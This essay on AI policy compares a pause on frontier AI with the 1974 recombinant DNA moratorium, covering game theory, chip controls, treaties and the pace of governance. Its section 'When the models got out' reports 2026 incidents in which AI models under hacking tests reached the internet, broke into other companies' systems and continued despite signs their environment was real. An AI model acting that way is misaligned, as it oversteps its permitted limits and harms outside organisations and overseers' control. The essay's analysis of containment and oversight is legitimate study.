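The biologists of 1974 gave up a few kinds of experiment for about seven months, and they could still use the same technique for many other purposes. An AI company that stops training its best models delays the product it depends on, while its rivals may continue. This difference probably explains more than any other why a pause was easier to hold in biology. In some ways, though, frontier AI should be easier to halt.

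### Seven features compared

| Feature | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Frontier AI, 2026 | Easier to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Any competent laboratory could take part | A few companies, with others close behind | AI |
| Who pays | Mostly public agencies | Mostly investors and customers | Biology |
| Commercial stakes | Products still years away | Products already on sale worldwide | Biology |
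| Rivalry between states | Little open rivalry over the technique | The United States and China compete for the lead | Biology |
| Defining the risky work | By which DNA a scientist joins | By computing power or test results, which track danger loosely | Biology |
| Seeing a breach | Easy to hide, but of little use until published | Large training runs are hard to hide, but secret work can pay | Unclear |
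| Containment | Weakened bacteria in prospect | No accepted method for a model in general use | Biology |

A pause would be easier to hold in AI in one respect, because few developers work at the frontier. Cohen (2013) writes in *DNA cloning* that the method he invented with Herbert Boyer was open to "virtually any laboratory having modest genetic and biochemical capabilities". Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, so a halt would need the consent of far fewer people. But the astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that agreement was easier in 1975 because biology was a small field. Although there were many more laboratories than there are frontier AI companies, their scientists belonged to what Fredrickson describes as a single worldwide profession that largely regulated itself.

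A few public agencies also paid for most of the biology. The NIH supported laboratories across the United States and some in Europe, including those of François Jacob and Jacques Monod in Paris, and the Medical Research Council largely funded the leading British laboratories. No agency has a similar hold over AI companies. In September 2026, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards potentially record-breaking share offerings, although OpenAI had postponed its offering for the year to work on safety. Anthropic went ahead in November and raised about $81 billion, which the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever.

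In AI, rivalry between states makes stopping alone look pointless. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. In 1975 governments did not treat a lead in gene cloning as decisive, and the Soviet delegation at Asilomar joined the consensus, though its government was secretly developing biological weapons.

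Dangerous AI work is also harder to define than the biologists' two types of experiment. A developer can calculate how much computing a training run will use, but Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much computing is needed to produce dangerous abilities.

A biologist could have secretly broken the moratorium at an ordinary lab bench, but had little to gain without publishing. A large AI training run is harder to hide, because it needs a data centre whose electricity use outsiders can measure, but a company can profit from the finished model without explaining how it was made. Better training methods are easier to hide, because they may exist only in a company's code and its employees' heads.

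The biologists could also end their pause by using weakened bacteria. AI companies can cut training off from the internet, as OpenAI now does, but that protects outsiders only until the company releases the model to customers who want it to browse the web and run software. In this respect AI is more like the frost-fighting bacterium of the 1980s, which had to be released outdoors to be useful to farmers.

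### A game with two developers

A simple game shows why developers might race even if they would all prefer to pause. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. The first number in each pair is A's result and the second is B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
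| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A by 1 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by pausing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose somebody imposes a penalty of 2 on any developer that races. If B pauses, A gets 4 − 2 = 2 by racing, which is less than the 3 it gets by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 − 2 = 0 by racing, which is less than the 1 it gets by pausing. Pausing is now A's better choice whatever B does, and neither developer has to trust the other.

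From June 1976, a laboratory that broke the NIH guidelines risked losing its NIH grants, which paid for far more than the forbidden experiment. Such a penalty can work even if it is rarely applied, as long as developers expect it.

In this game, a penalty above 1 is enough to make pausing the better choice if every racer is caught. If inspectors catch only some racers, a penalty of 2 has to fall on more than half of them, and a penalty of 10 on just over one in ten. A small fine for secret AI training might therefore achieve very little, while the threat of losing access to chips or customers could work even with patchy inspection.

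The game assumes that both developers would rather pause together than race together, but some people in the industry may not. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, for example, opposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026. A developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated may see a joint pause as a loss, in which case a promise that others will stop too gives it no reason to join.

### Why the moratorium held without a penalty

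NIH penalties can't explain why scientists kept to the moratorium, because the NIH guidelines came into force sixteen months after it ended. Scientists may have expected rules to follow, since the 1974 letter asked the NIH for them, but nobody had threatened to withdraw grants. More likely, the biologists were in a different game from the one described above.

Biologists had less to gain from racing alone. A scientist who published a forbidden experiment would have received some credit but also a good deal of anger. Scientists also judged one another's grant applications, as Fredrickson notes, so a bad reputation could cost them funding even without a formal rule. Suppose this disapproval lowers the payoff for racing while the other pauses from 4 to 2.5. Racing alone is then worse than pausing together, which has a payoff of 3.

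Disapproval works only while most people keep to the agreement. If everyone is racing, nobody is in a position to complain, and racing still has a payoff of 2, compared with 1 for pausing alone. This version of the game has two stable outcomes, one in which both pause and one in which both race. *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026), an American public radio story, describes an AI slowdown as a problem where nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. That fits this second game better than the first, in which a developer would race even if it knew everyone else had stopped.

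An open letter can bring about a pause in the second game but not in the first. If scientists want to pause as long as others do, a public appeal from eleven leading colleagues gives them good reason to think that others will.

The biologists had also practised this kind of restraint on a small scale. For almost a year after the first cloning experiments, a plasmid called pSC101 was the only one known to work for copying foreign DNA in *E. coli*. An August 1974 memo, *Self-Regulation re: Molecular Cloning Experiments*, evidently written by Stanley Cohen, explains how he controlled its distribution. Before sending out the plasmid, he required a statement that the recipient would not use it to put DNA from tumour viruses or human disease viruses into bacteria. Recipients also agreed not to create combinations of antibiotic resistance unknown in nature or pass the plasmid on.

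Cohen had no way to enforce these promises once the plasmid had left his laboratory, but he knew of no breach. He was not a neutral witness, since he worried that outsiders would impose strict rules and urged the memo's recipient to tell people in England how responsible scientists had been. He also mentioned a very few scientists who might have been willing to do hazardous experiments. Still, the arrangement shows that the plasmid was briefly a scarce tool that its owner could refuse to share, something like advanced chips today. That control would not have lasted long, because by November 1974 a Stanford group had reported that altered bacterial viruses could also carry foreign DNA.

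Scientists also had to give up little to comply. According to Grace, the 1974 letter covered only a short list of experiments, partly so that others would accept it.

Finally, biologists expected to deal with one another for decades. Suppose the developers play the first game repeatedly, and each pauses only as long as the other always has. A developer that races gains 1 in the first round (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3), so pausing is the better choice if it expects more than one further round on average. Biologists easily met that condition. An AI company that expects recursive self-improvement to decide the contest may think there will be no further rounds, so it has little to lose by breaking a promise.

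### RAND's four comparisons

Vermeer compared AI with four earlier technologies for RAND in 2024 and set out when the rules for each might suit it.

| Technology | Main likeness to AI | Main difference from AI | When its model fits AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Civil and military uses, high cost of entry, fear of catastrophe | Its products are physical objects or events that others can track | AI is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical equipment that people can monitor |
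| The internet | Its products are information, mainly for civilian use | No obvious threat to safety at the start | AI poses minimal risks |
| Genetic engineering | Researchers themselves point out the dangers | Work on physical organisms, and broad agreement about the risks | AI is dangerous but cheap to develop |
| Encryption | Software with civil and military uses | Began in government, with smaller security risks | Mainly a warning about the same cheap but dangerous AI |

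In the nuclear case, Vermeer thinks countries might set up an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would have to assure other countries that they could share the benefits without building their own advanced systems. In the internet case, governments would pay for useful research and leave most standards to private groups. In the genetic engineering case, trusted bodies such as the National Academies would help researchers and companies agree on guidelines.

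Encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, is the least familiar comparison and perhaps the most useful. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency feared that strong encryption would spread abroad and make spying harder. It tried and failed to stop public funding of academic encryption research, then won some cooperation by talking openly with academics. For about two decades the government treated encryption products as munitions and restricted their export.

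That agreement broke down as banks, shops and hospitals began to need secure communications. Determined users abroad obtained strong encryption anyway, and American companies lost sales to foreign ones. The restrictions also encouraged manufacturers to build in weak "export-grade" versions, which helped cause security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023. Vermeer concludes that governments should be wary of any plan that relies heavily on controlling software or model weights.

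Frontier AI now seems to resemble both nuclear technology and encryption. Training a leading model takes expensive equipment that governments can count, as in the nuclear case. But the finished model is a file, and if a company publishes it or a thief copies it, encryption becomes the closer comparison. Controls on AI are therefore likely to work best before or during training.

One of Vermeer's contrasts is doubtful. Because biological weapons are banned internationally, he treats them separately and says that recombinant DNA, unlike AI, did not have both civil and military uses. But the Soviet biological weapons programme used recombinant DNA methods despite the ban. The biologists' advantage was that they could leave military uses off their agenda even though such uses existed.

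Vermeer also argues that a moratorium on AI is unlikely to succeed unless people agree on which risks it should address. He points out that even many who signed the 2023 letter promptly ignored it. He thought an incident that made the public starkly aware of the danger might change this. The break-ins of summer 2026 partly tested that idea. They helped prompt calls to slow down and some pauses at individual companies, but no joint halt, so his doubts have held up fairly well so far.

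### What could replace the NIH's leverage?

Without control of the funding, governments would need another way to discourage racing. People have proposed chip controls, licences and a treaty with inspections.

Scher and colleagues offer the most detailed plan. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published Grace's study, and believe that AI much more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods. They want the United States and China to lead an agreement that would last until such systems can be made safe, possibly for decades. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the upper limit.

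The plan relies mainly on controlling chips. Governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and allow no group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip carried out 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, an unmonitored group of 16 would take about two years to reach the upper limit, but only a week to reach the lower one. Breaking the ban in secret would therefore be slow, but avoiding monitoring would be fairly easy.

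The main objection to chip controls, as to other computing thresholds, is that better training methods make them out of date. Scher and colleagues accept this and would also restrict research into such methods, using interviews and whistleblowers to detect breaches. The agreement would then be much broader than the 1974 moratorium, which covered two types of experiment. Computer scientists might have to avoid whole lines of research, and inspectors would have to look for prohibited research as well as equipment.

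Under a licensing system, a developer would need official permission to train or release a powerful model. Dario Amodei's proposal to let auditors block training would work similarly. Scher and colleagues object that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make very advanced AI reliably share human values, so an agency would have no sound basis for granting a licence. The agency could refuse every application until somebody found a method, but that would amount to a pause. Developers in other countries would need a licence only if their governments adopted the same system.

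A treaty would deal with foreign developers, but China and the United States would each need to know that the other was not cheating. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuing physical access to chips at first and also letting each country use its own intelligence agencies. Members could impose sanctions on countries that stayed out and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

The main objection to the treaty is that neither government seems willing to sign it, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They also concede that the treaty would give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They think these drawbacks are worth accepting to avoid even a 10 per cent chance of extinction. A government that puts the chance much lower, or doubts that the inspections would work, could reasonably refuse.

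Smaller agreements may be easier to reach. According to ABC News, Amodei thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He thought an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared that limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side able to deter the other. The comparison helps explain why rivals might agree to a limit, but it is less useful for inspection, because missiles are much easier to count than improvements in software.

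### Is AI too commercial and too useful to pause?

Paul Berg, who helped organize the 1975 Asilomar meeting, argued in a 2004 article that the scientists there settled how to handle recombinant DNA before a lasting opposition had formed, and that they all had a stake in letting the research continue. He thought a similar meeting would fail on newer disputes, such as those over stem cells and engineered crops, because of economic self-interest and deep ethical disagreement. In 2008 he urged scientists at public institutions to work with the public on rules early, because once company scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late".

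Both conditions Berg feared are present in AI, although he was not writing about it. Companies lead the research, and people disagree about whether the main danger is extinction, unemployment, bias or falling behind China. AI is also useful in far more ways than recombinant DNA was in 1974, when no patient was waiting for a drug made with it. A long halt would probably delay some medical and scientific work that people badly want.

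The objection is weaker against a halt to training than against a halt to use. If companies stopped training more capable models, customers could keep using the existing ones, and Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to allow this. The halt would mainly hold back future improvements and hurt the investors who had paid for them.

Commercial interests do not always work against safety rules. Grace reports that companies followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most academic laboratories, partly because they had more money to spend on safety. But the guidelines allowed companies to continue careful work, and a rule that makes a product more expensive is much easier to follow than one that stops its development.

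### Does citing Asilomar help insiders?

Other critics worry more about who would write the terms of a pause than about whether AI companies would keep to it. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that Asilomar has come to stand for responsible self-regulation, and that the Future of Life Institute drew on this reputation by holding its 2017 AI meeting there. Like the biologists, the institute invited the participants and let them decide which dangers to discuss. Leading critics of the industry, such as the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, did not take part.

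Blue and Hogan think the AI meeting copied the weaknesses of the 1975 biology conference without one of its strengths. The biologists mostly worked with public money and discussed laboratory hazards they understood. The AI meeting brought together wealthy people and companies with a financial interest in the technology, and it focused largely on distant catastrophes, which Blue and Hogan think drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, including discrimination and surveillance. They also report that people who met in 2000 to mark the biology conference's anniversary, including many of its organisers, agreed that its model no longer suited new technologies, partly because of commercial conflicts of interest.

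Blue and Hogan's criticism of the 2017 meeting seems largely fair, since the meeting's principles required so little of their signatories. It applies less well to the 2023 letter, which they treat as part of the same process, because that letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not stop. They also give no measurement showing that concern about extinction has reduced work on present harms. Some policies, such as incident reporting and independent audits, could help with both.

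People who share Blue and Hogan's worry have a better precedent in the citizens' review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave residents from outside the field a real say in the rules.

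## Is AI governance early, late or well paced?

AI governance can look 72 years late or three years early, depending on the date from which one counts.

The length of the delay also depends on which response is chosen as the end date. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release, the first joint commitment by frontier developers. In August 2025 the EU began to apply the first binding rules still in force that require such developers to assess and reduce serious risks. Other end dates are possible, but China's rules of August 2023, which came before the EU's, mainly concern the content chatbots produce for the public, and OpenAI acted alone when it held back GPT-2 in 2019.

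| Starting point | Interval | To the promises of July 2023 | To the EU rules of August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing's lecture, 1951 | Warning | 72 years | 74 years |
| I. J. Good's article, 1965 | Warning | 58 years | 60 years |
| Deep learning's breakthrough, 2012 | Capability | 11 years | 13 years |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Capability | 8 months | 2 years 8 months |
| First disclosed break-ins by AI agents, July 2026 | Capability or harm | −3 years | −1 year |

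The longest warning intervals are the least informative. Good described recursive self-improvement correctly but thought that an "ultraintelligent machine" would probably arrive in the twentieth century, a forecast that the online *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) lists as failed. A government that took Good seriously in 1965 would have had nothing to restrict. The warning interval is four months if counted from the open letter of March 2023.

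The 2012 date has a similar problem. That autumn, a neural network, a program that learns from examples, won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Most later AI systems, including ChatGPT, use the same general approach. But the 2012 program could only classify photographs, and nobody could have used it to break into a company's computers.

ChatGPT is a better starting point for harms such as disinformation, and the break-ins of 2026 are a better one for the loss of control over AI agents. Measured from the break-ins, the interval is negative because the rules came first. This only means that some restriction existed, and it may not have covered the hazard. It is doubtful whether the EU's rules apply to a model that escapes during a test.

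### AI beside the earlier cases

The last column of this table shows the time between the first restriction of any kind and the first rule backed by law or funding.

| Technology | Warning interval | Capability interval | Harm interval | Wait for a binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 3 years | 1 year 4 months | No value | 1 year 11 months |
| Nuclear fission | About 1½ years | −5 years | −5 years | About 6 years |
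| Chlorofluorocarbons | 1 year | 47 years | −10 years | None |
| More dangerous viruses | 8 years | About 4 months | Disputed | 2 years 9 months, to the funding pause of 2014 |
| Heritable genome editing | 9 months | −3 years | −3 years | None where national laws already existed |
| Mirror life | 1 year 7 months | Negative, size unknown | No value | None |
| Frontier AI | 72 years from Turing, 4 months from the 2023 letter | 8 months from ChatGPT | Disputed; −3 years from the break-ins | 2 years |

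Measured by elapsed time, AI governance isn't unusually slow. Frontier developers made their first joint commitments sooner after ChatGPT than biologists did after the first cloning experiment, and binding rules followed after almost the same interval in both cases.

The two cases are less alike than they seem. The NIH could withdraw grants as soon as it issued its guidelines, while the European Commission could not enforce its rules for another year. AI also changed faster than recombinant DNA research. Biologists in 1976 were still doing much the same kinds of experiment as in 1974, but between July 2023 and August 2025 AI models went from mostly answering questions to carrying out long tasks on their own.

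### Rules for systems nobody had built

The best argument that strict rules would be premature comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They mean that inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them are separate stages, and that the later stages take a long time. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners reorganised buildings and work around it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that calling AI normal does not mean it is mundane or predictable.

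If AI spreads in the same way, most harms will appear on a small scale first, and governments will have time to respond. Rules designed for an imagined superintelligence could then do more harm than good. For example, limiting who may build advanced models could leave society dependent on a few companies, so that a failure at one of them would do more damage. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, meaning better able to absorb harm and recover from it.

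Some evidence supports this position. The first draft of the EU's AI Act focused on products with one known purpose, and ChatGPT made it out of date before it became law. Developers who ignored the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause built more capable models without causing a catastrophe, so the pause would have delayed useful products for a benefit that is hard to identify in hindsight.

It is harder to establish how much regulation hinders innovation. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if the rules were too demanding, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites, but the company stayed. Abiri argues that good rules can even encourage innovation, but much of the research behind that claim concerns environmental regulation, so it is weak evidence about AI.

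Another test of the position is whether people had exaggerated what AI would soon be able to do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
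| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes four times out of five | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

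Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that imagines an extremely fast rise to superhuman AI, was fairly accurate. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as quickly as it described.

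Over longer periods, experts have often made the opposite mistake and predicted progress too early. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* lists many such examples, but it includes only forecasts that failed or are still open, so it cannot show how often forecasters were right. Todd's evidence covers only 18 months, but it suggests that a government following expert opinion since early 2025 would have prepared too slowly.

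Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. This fits the normal technology view, which concerns how quickly people adopt AI more than how quickly it improves. The view is least convincing for hazards that don't depend on adoption. For example, a model can break into a hospital's network while it is still in its developer's laboratory and has no customers.

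### When the models got out

Something close to this happened in 2026, and it is the strongest evidence that governance is too late. Several companies were testing how well their models could hack. The tests were supposed to stay inside closed or simulated networks, but models reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and METR later investigated how the models had reasoned and worked together. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

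Anthropic explained its four cases that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. The models found evidence that their surroundings were real, gave it too little weight and recklessly carried on with the task. Anthropic found no sign that they had tried to hide anything, but judged their behaviour misaligned.

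The configuration error was an ordinary human mistake, and better procedures can make such mistakes rarer. The models' behaviour is more worrying, because developers cannot yet count on a model to stop when something looks wrong.

In 1974 biologists feared that something they had made would leave the laboratory and cause harm. As far as anyone knows this never happened, whereas some AI models did get out. From 1976 the NIH required biologists to match containment to the risk before starting an experiment. No comparable binding rule covered AI developers' tests, even though the heads of three leading AI companies had publicly compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war in May 2023.

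Abiri thinks governments are making this worse by abandoning safeguards to win a race. He expects the damage to come in stages, with cyberattacks and disinformation first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that people cannot control. The break-ins make the first stage more plausible, though they came from testing errors rather than an enemy's attack.

One can also see the incidents as a timely warning. The companies disclosed them, OpenAI later improved its containment, and the White House Accord of September included a request that developers prevent break-ins. Whether these responses are quick enough depends on how soon much more capable models arrive.

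### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI is helping to build better AI, governments have less time to respond than past progress would suggest. The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

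METR is quite unsure of the exact figure and would not be surprised by a true value of 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main measurement, which combines scores from many tests, gives 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

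METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and that they found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not extend to messier work.

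Outsiders cannot fully check any of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying publishing it could help other developers move faster.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. AI was taking over some parts of the research, but people remained involved. Decrypt reported that month that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

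A large speedup in one part of model development can produce a much smaller end-to-end speedup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing code takes 40 per cent of the time needed to develop a model, and that AI makes coding ten times as fast. The total time falls from 100 days to 60 + 4 = 64, so the whole process is only about 1.6 times as fast. If coding takes 10 per cent of the time, the total falls to 91 days, and the gain would be easy to miss.

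The two findings could both be true, since they concern different companies and METR measured test scores while Google assessed its whole research process. But Google soon changed its emphasis. On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Companies have a reason to sound impressive when promoting new models and reassuring when reporting on safety.

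Some of the faster progress also comes from a new training method, which can have this effect without any AI doing the research. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress has sped up on three of four measures, and scores have risen two to three times as fast for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering.

AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, and perhaps elsewhere, by a worthwhile amount. The speed-up surprised even specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

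The episode also tested an if-then commitment in Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. The threshold is met if the company observes AI doubling the pace of progress or expects it to. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, although the company had said only that it might do so imminently. Four days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

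METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. When a company decides for itself whether it has reached a threshold, the response can easily start months late.

### Six generations in three years

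Suppose a law takes three years from its first draft until its first obligations take effect, which is faster than the EU AI Act. One generation of models here means the progress that developers used to make in a typical year.

- At the old pace, three generations pass before the law applies.
- At twice the old pace, six generations pass.
- If the pace is twice the old one in the first year and then doubles every year, 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 generations pass.

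For a law to apply within three generations, lawmakers would have to finish it in 18 months at the doubled pace, or in 15 months if the pace kept doubling.

METR used to estimate that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on newer METR data, puts the growth at about tenfold a year. If lawmakers start work when the best model can do tasks that take a skilled person one hour, then three years later, at the old rate, the best model can do tasks that take about 35 hours, or roughly a working week. At the faster rate, it can do tasks that take 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work.

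Nobody should rely on such a long extrapolation, and the post itself predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Lawmakers may therefore not know which of these paths they are on.

Some rules stay useful longer than others when AI advances quickly. A duty to report security breaches makes sense whether a model can work for an hour or for six months, but a threshold based on the number of operations used to train a model soon goes out of date unless an agency can change it quickly.

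### Disclosure first, stricter duties later

People who think the pace has been about right can point to this difference. Governments began with measures that cost little and were easy to correct, such as testing institutes, published safety plans and incident reports. They can add stricter duties as evidence shows a need. This approach avoids locking in rules for the wrong technology and gives officials time to learn how AI development works before they try to control it.

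*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defends a similar strategy for developers. It argues that nobody can wait to observe the most severe harms before preparing for them. It proposes preparing first for dangers whose causes are already foreseeable and leaving more speculative ones until later.

The plan by Shah and colleagues assumes that AI will not make large, sudden jumps in ability when developers add only a little more computing power or research effort. If that holds, developers can test each model, then find and fix weaknesses in their safeguards before the next one. But AI could still change a lot in a year. Shah and colleagues accept that if AI automates research, people may have "very little calendar time in which to notice and react".

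A developer can test every new model, but a legislature cannot pass a law for each one. Gradual tightening is therefore a better plan for a developer, or for an agency that can revise its own rules, than for a legislature.

Starting with light rules for AI also reverses the NIH's order of strict rules first and looser ones later. Early mistakes under light AI rules may harm other people's security, whereas those under the NIH rules mostly delayed researchers.

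So far governments have carried out the first half of the plan better than the second. In the United States, the state laws mostly require disclosure, and the federal response to the break-ins was a voluntary accord. Starting with transparency and testing was reasonable in 2023. By late 2026 there was strong evidence for binding rules on how companies contain their models during tests, and governments were late to act on it.

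### Different answers for different risks

Misuse of AI to make biological weapons has had the earliest response. Several companies added safeguards in 2025, when no such attack was publicly known. The harm interval has no value yet, which would be the case whether the precaution was successful or unnecessary. The safeguards are voluntary, and they do little against someone who removes them from a published model.

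Warnings about loss of control came earliest, but the response was late. Developers improved their containment after models had reached other people's systems. But if the feared harm is a catastrophe rather than a break-in, there may still be time to act, and the incidents of summer 2026 will count as the warning.

Governments have done little that specifically addresses AI's effect on jobs. It is too soon to call that late, because large effects on total employment have not appeared. Waiting is also safer than it would be with a model that escapes human control, since job losses show up in regular statistics and governments can then expand benefits or training. Waiting would be much less safe if AI became able to do most office work within a year or two.

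Governments have been slowest to respond to everyday harms, although these were the easiest to see. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm. The EU's strict rules for such high-risk uses will not apply until December 2027. People began posting AI-made sexual videos of real women in 2017, and the AI Act's ban on systems that generate such material took effect nine years later, although some countries had already made sharing the videos a crime. Lawmakers knew about these harms and in some cases had already drafted the rules, but they were slow to agree on them, and the technical standards were late.
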